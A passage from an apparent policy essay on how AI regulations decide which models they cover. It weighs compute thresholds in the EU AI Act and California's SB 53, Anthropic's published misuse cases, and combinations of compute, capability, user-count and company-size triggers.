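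The usual reply is that regulators can update the threshold. The EU can do this more easily than California. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can amend its threshold by delegated act, without a new law, while California's SB 53 only requires an annual reassessment. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, and the legislature doesn't have to adopt them.

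But regulators who can update a threshold may not do so. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission made the review a priority in February 2026. In May, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* still gave the threshold as 10^25 and described it as "currently under review".

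It is also unclear whether the compute threshold should be raised or lowered. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, since dangerous abilities will need less compute, but evidence that models just above it are fairly harmless would be a reason to raise it. The Commission can correct some individual mistakes by accepting a provider's arguments or designating a smaller model. To designate a smaller model, however, it needs evidence of the model's capabilities or impact, and the threshold was meant to avoid the harder work of assessing these. Compute still seems useful for deciding which providers to question first, but the case for relying on it gets weaker each year.

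### The models behind Anthropic's misuse cases

If the most dangerous misuse requires the most capable models, a trigger aimed at those models should cover most of it. The misuse cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 are some of the best evidence, but they are mixed. They involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one, a case of illicit distillation, involved its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes.

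This could mean safeguards based on capability work. Anthropic says Mythos has protections that greatly reduce its ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. Attackers may have tried the strongest models, met refusals and gone back to weaker ones. In that case, the company concentrated its protection where it mattered most, without first having to find out what every customer wanted.

It could also mean that attackers didn't need the strongest models. In one case, extortionists collected credentials for the systems of more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The surveillance platform in Mali and the fake dating profiles didn't require the best available model either. A law that covered only the few most capable models would have missed all of these operations.

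A more mundane explanation is that the strongest models had fewer users, or that customers had less time to misuse them. If these models handled 5% of Anthropic's traffic and attackers were as likely as anyone else to use them, there would be about a one in five chance that none of 30 published cases involved them. If they handled 20%, the chance would be about one in 800. Anthropic doesn't give their actual share of traffic. It also chose the cases because they were notable, and it may have missed some misuse.

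Both of the main readings are probably partly right, because safeguards can deter some attackers while others never need a stronger model. Anthropic could help show how much each reading explains by publishing how often people attempt misuse on each class of model. Many blocked attempts on Mythos would suggest that the safeguards are turning attackers away, while very few attempts would suggest that weaker models are enough for them.

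The finding is less damaging to legal thresholds than it may appear, because "weaker" here means weaker than Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's Opus models were its most capable when ASL-3 began, and they are probably above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. But the ASL-3 protections Anthropic activated for Opus 4 were aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not at uses such as building a phishing page. A model can therefore be above a threshold and have excellent safeguards against one kind of harm while people misuse it for another.

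### Combining triggers

Most serious proposals combine several triggers. Heim and Koessler suggest supplementing compute with capability tests, to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users, to catch the most widely used ones. The EU already considers some of these factors when it designates a model below the compute threshold. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy, and the tools it can use. The number of users is a modest step towards evidence of use. It indicates how many people an error might affect, and a provider can report it without reading conversations.

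Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a law that would be triggered by a powerful model but would impose duties on the whole company. This would address the theft of algorithms and small models working together, though the trigger would still need updating. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a definition that changes over time and is based on the capabilities relevant to each risk. Such a definition would track danger better than compute does, but a developer might not know whether the law covers its model until after training and testing it.

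A law can also regulate both models and uses, as the EU AI Act does. Suppose a software company adapts a chatbot's model to hiring by training it on past shortlists. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company becomes the provider of a new model only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that is more than 10^25 operations, far more than the company would need. So the rules for models would not apply to the company, but it would be subject to the rules for high-risk uses if it sold a product for ranking applicants.

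The table shows how much of the problem of determining use each trigger deals with.

| Trigger | Part it removes | Part it postpones | Part it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Knowing the use before deciding which developers have duties | Deciding which uses are dangerous, which the developer does in its risk assessment | What deployers do, and harm from small or distilled models |
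| Tested capability | Relabelling, and reading users' conversations before release | Telling harmful requests from legitimate ones, especially in cybersecurity | Harm from ordinary abilities, such as ranking people or averaging their income |
| Company size | Arguing over which model or version the law covers | Finding out which of the company's activities are risky | Small developers, and all companies that only use AI |

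Capability triggers work best when an ability is rare, the possible harm is severe, and few people have a legitimate need for it. Help with biological weapons fits this description well. Ranking CVs meets none of these conditions, since almost any chatbot can do it and most people who ask are doing ordinary work. Even if a trigger covered it, the regulator would still have to ask the employer which of the 200 applicants the recruiter had read about.
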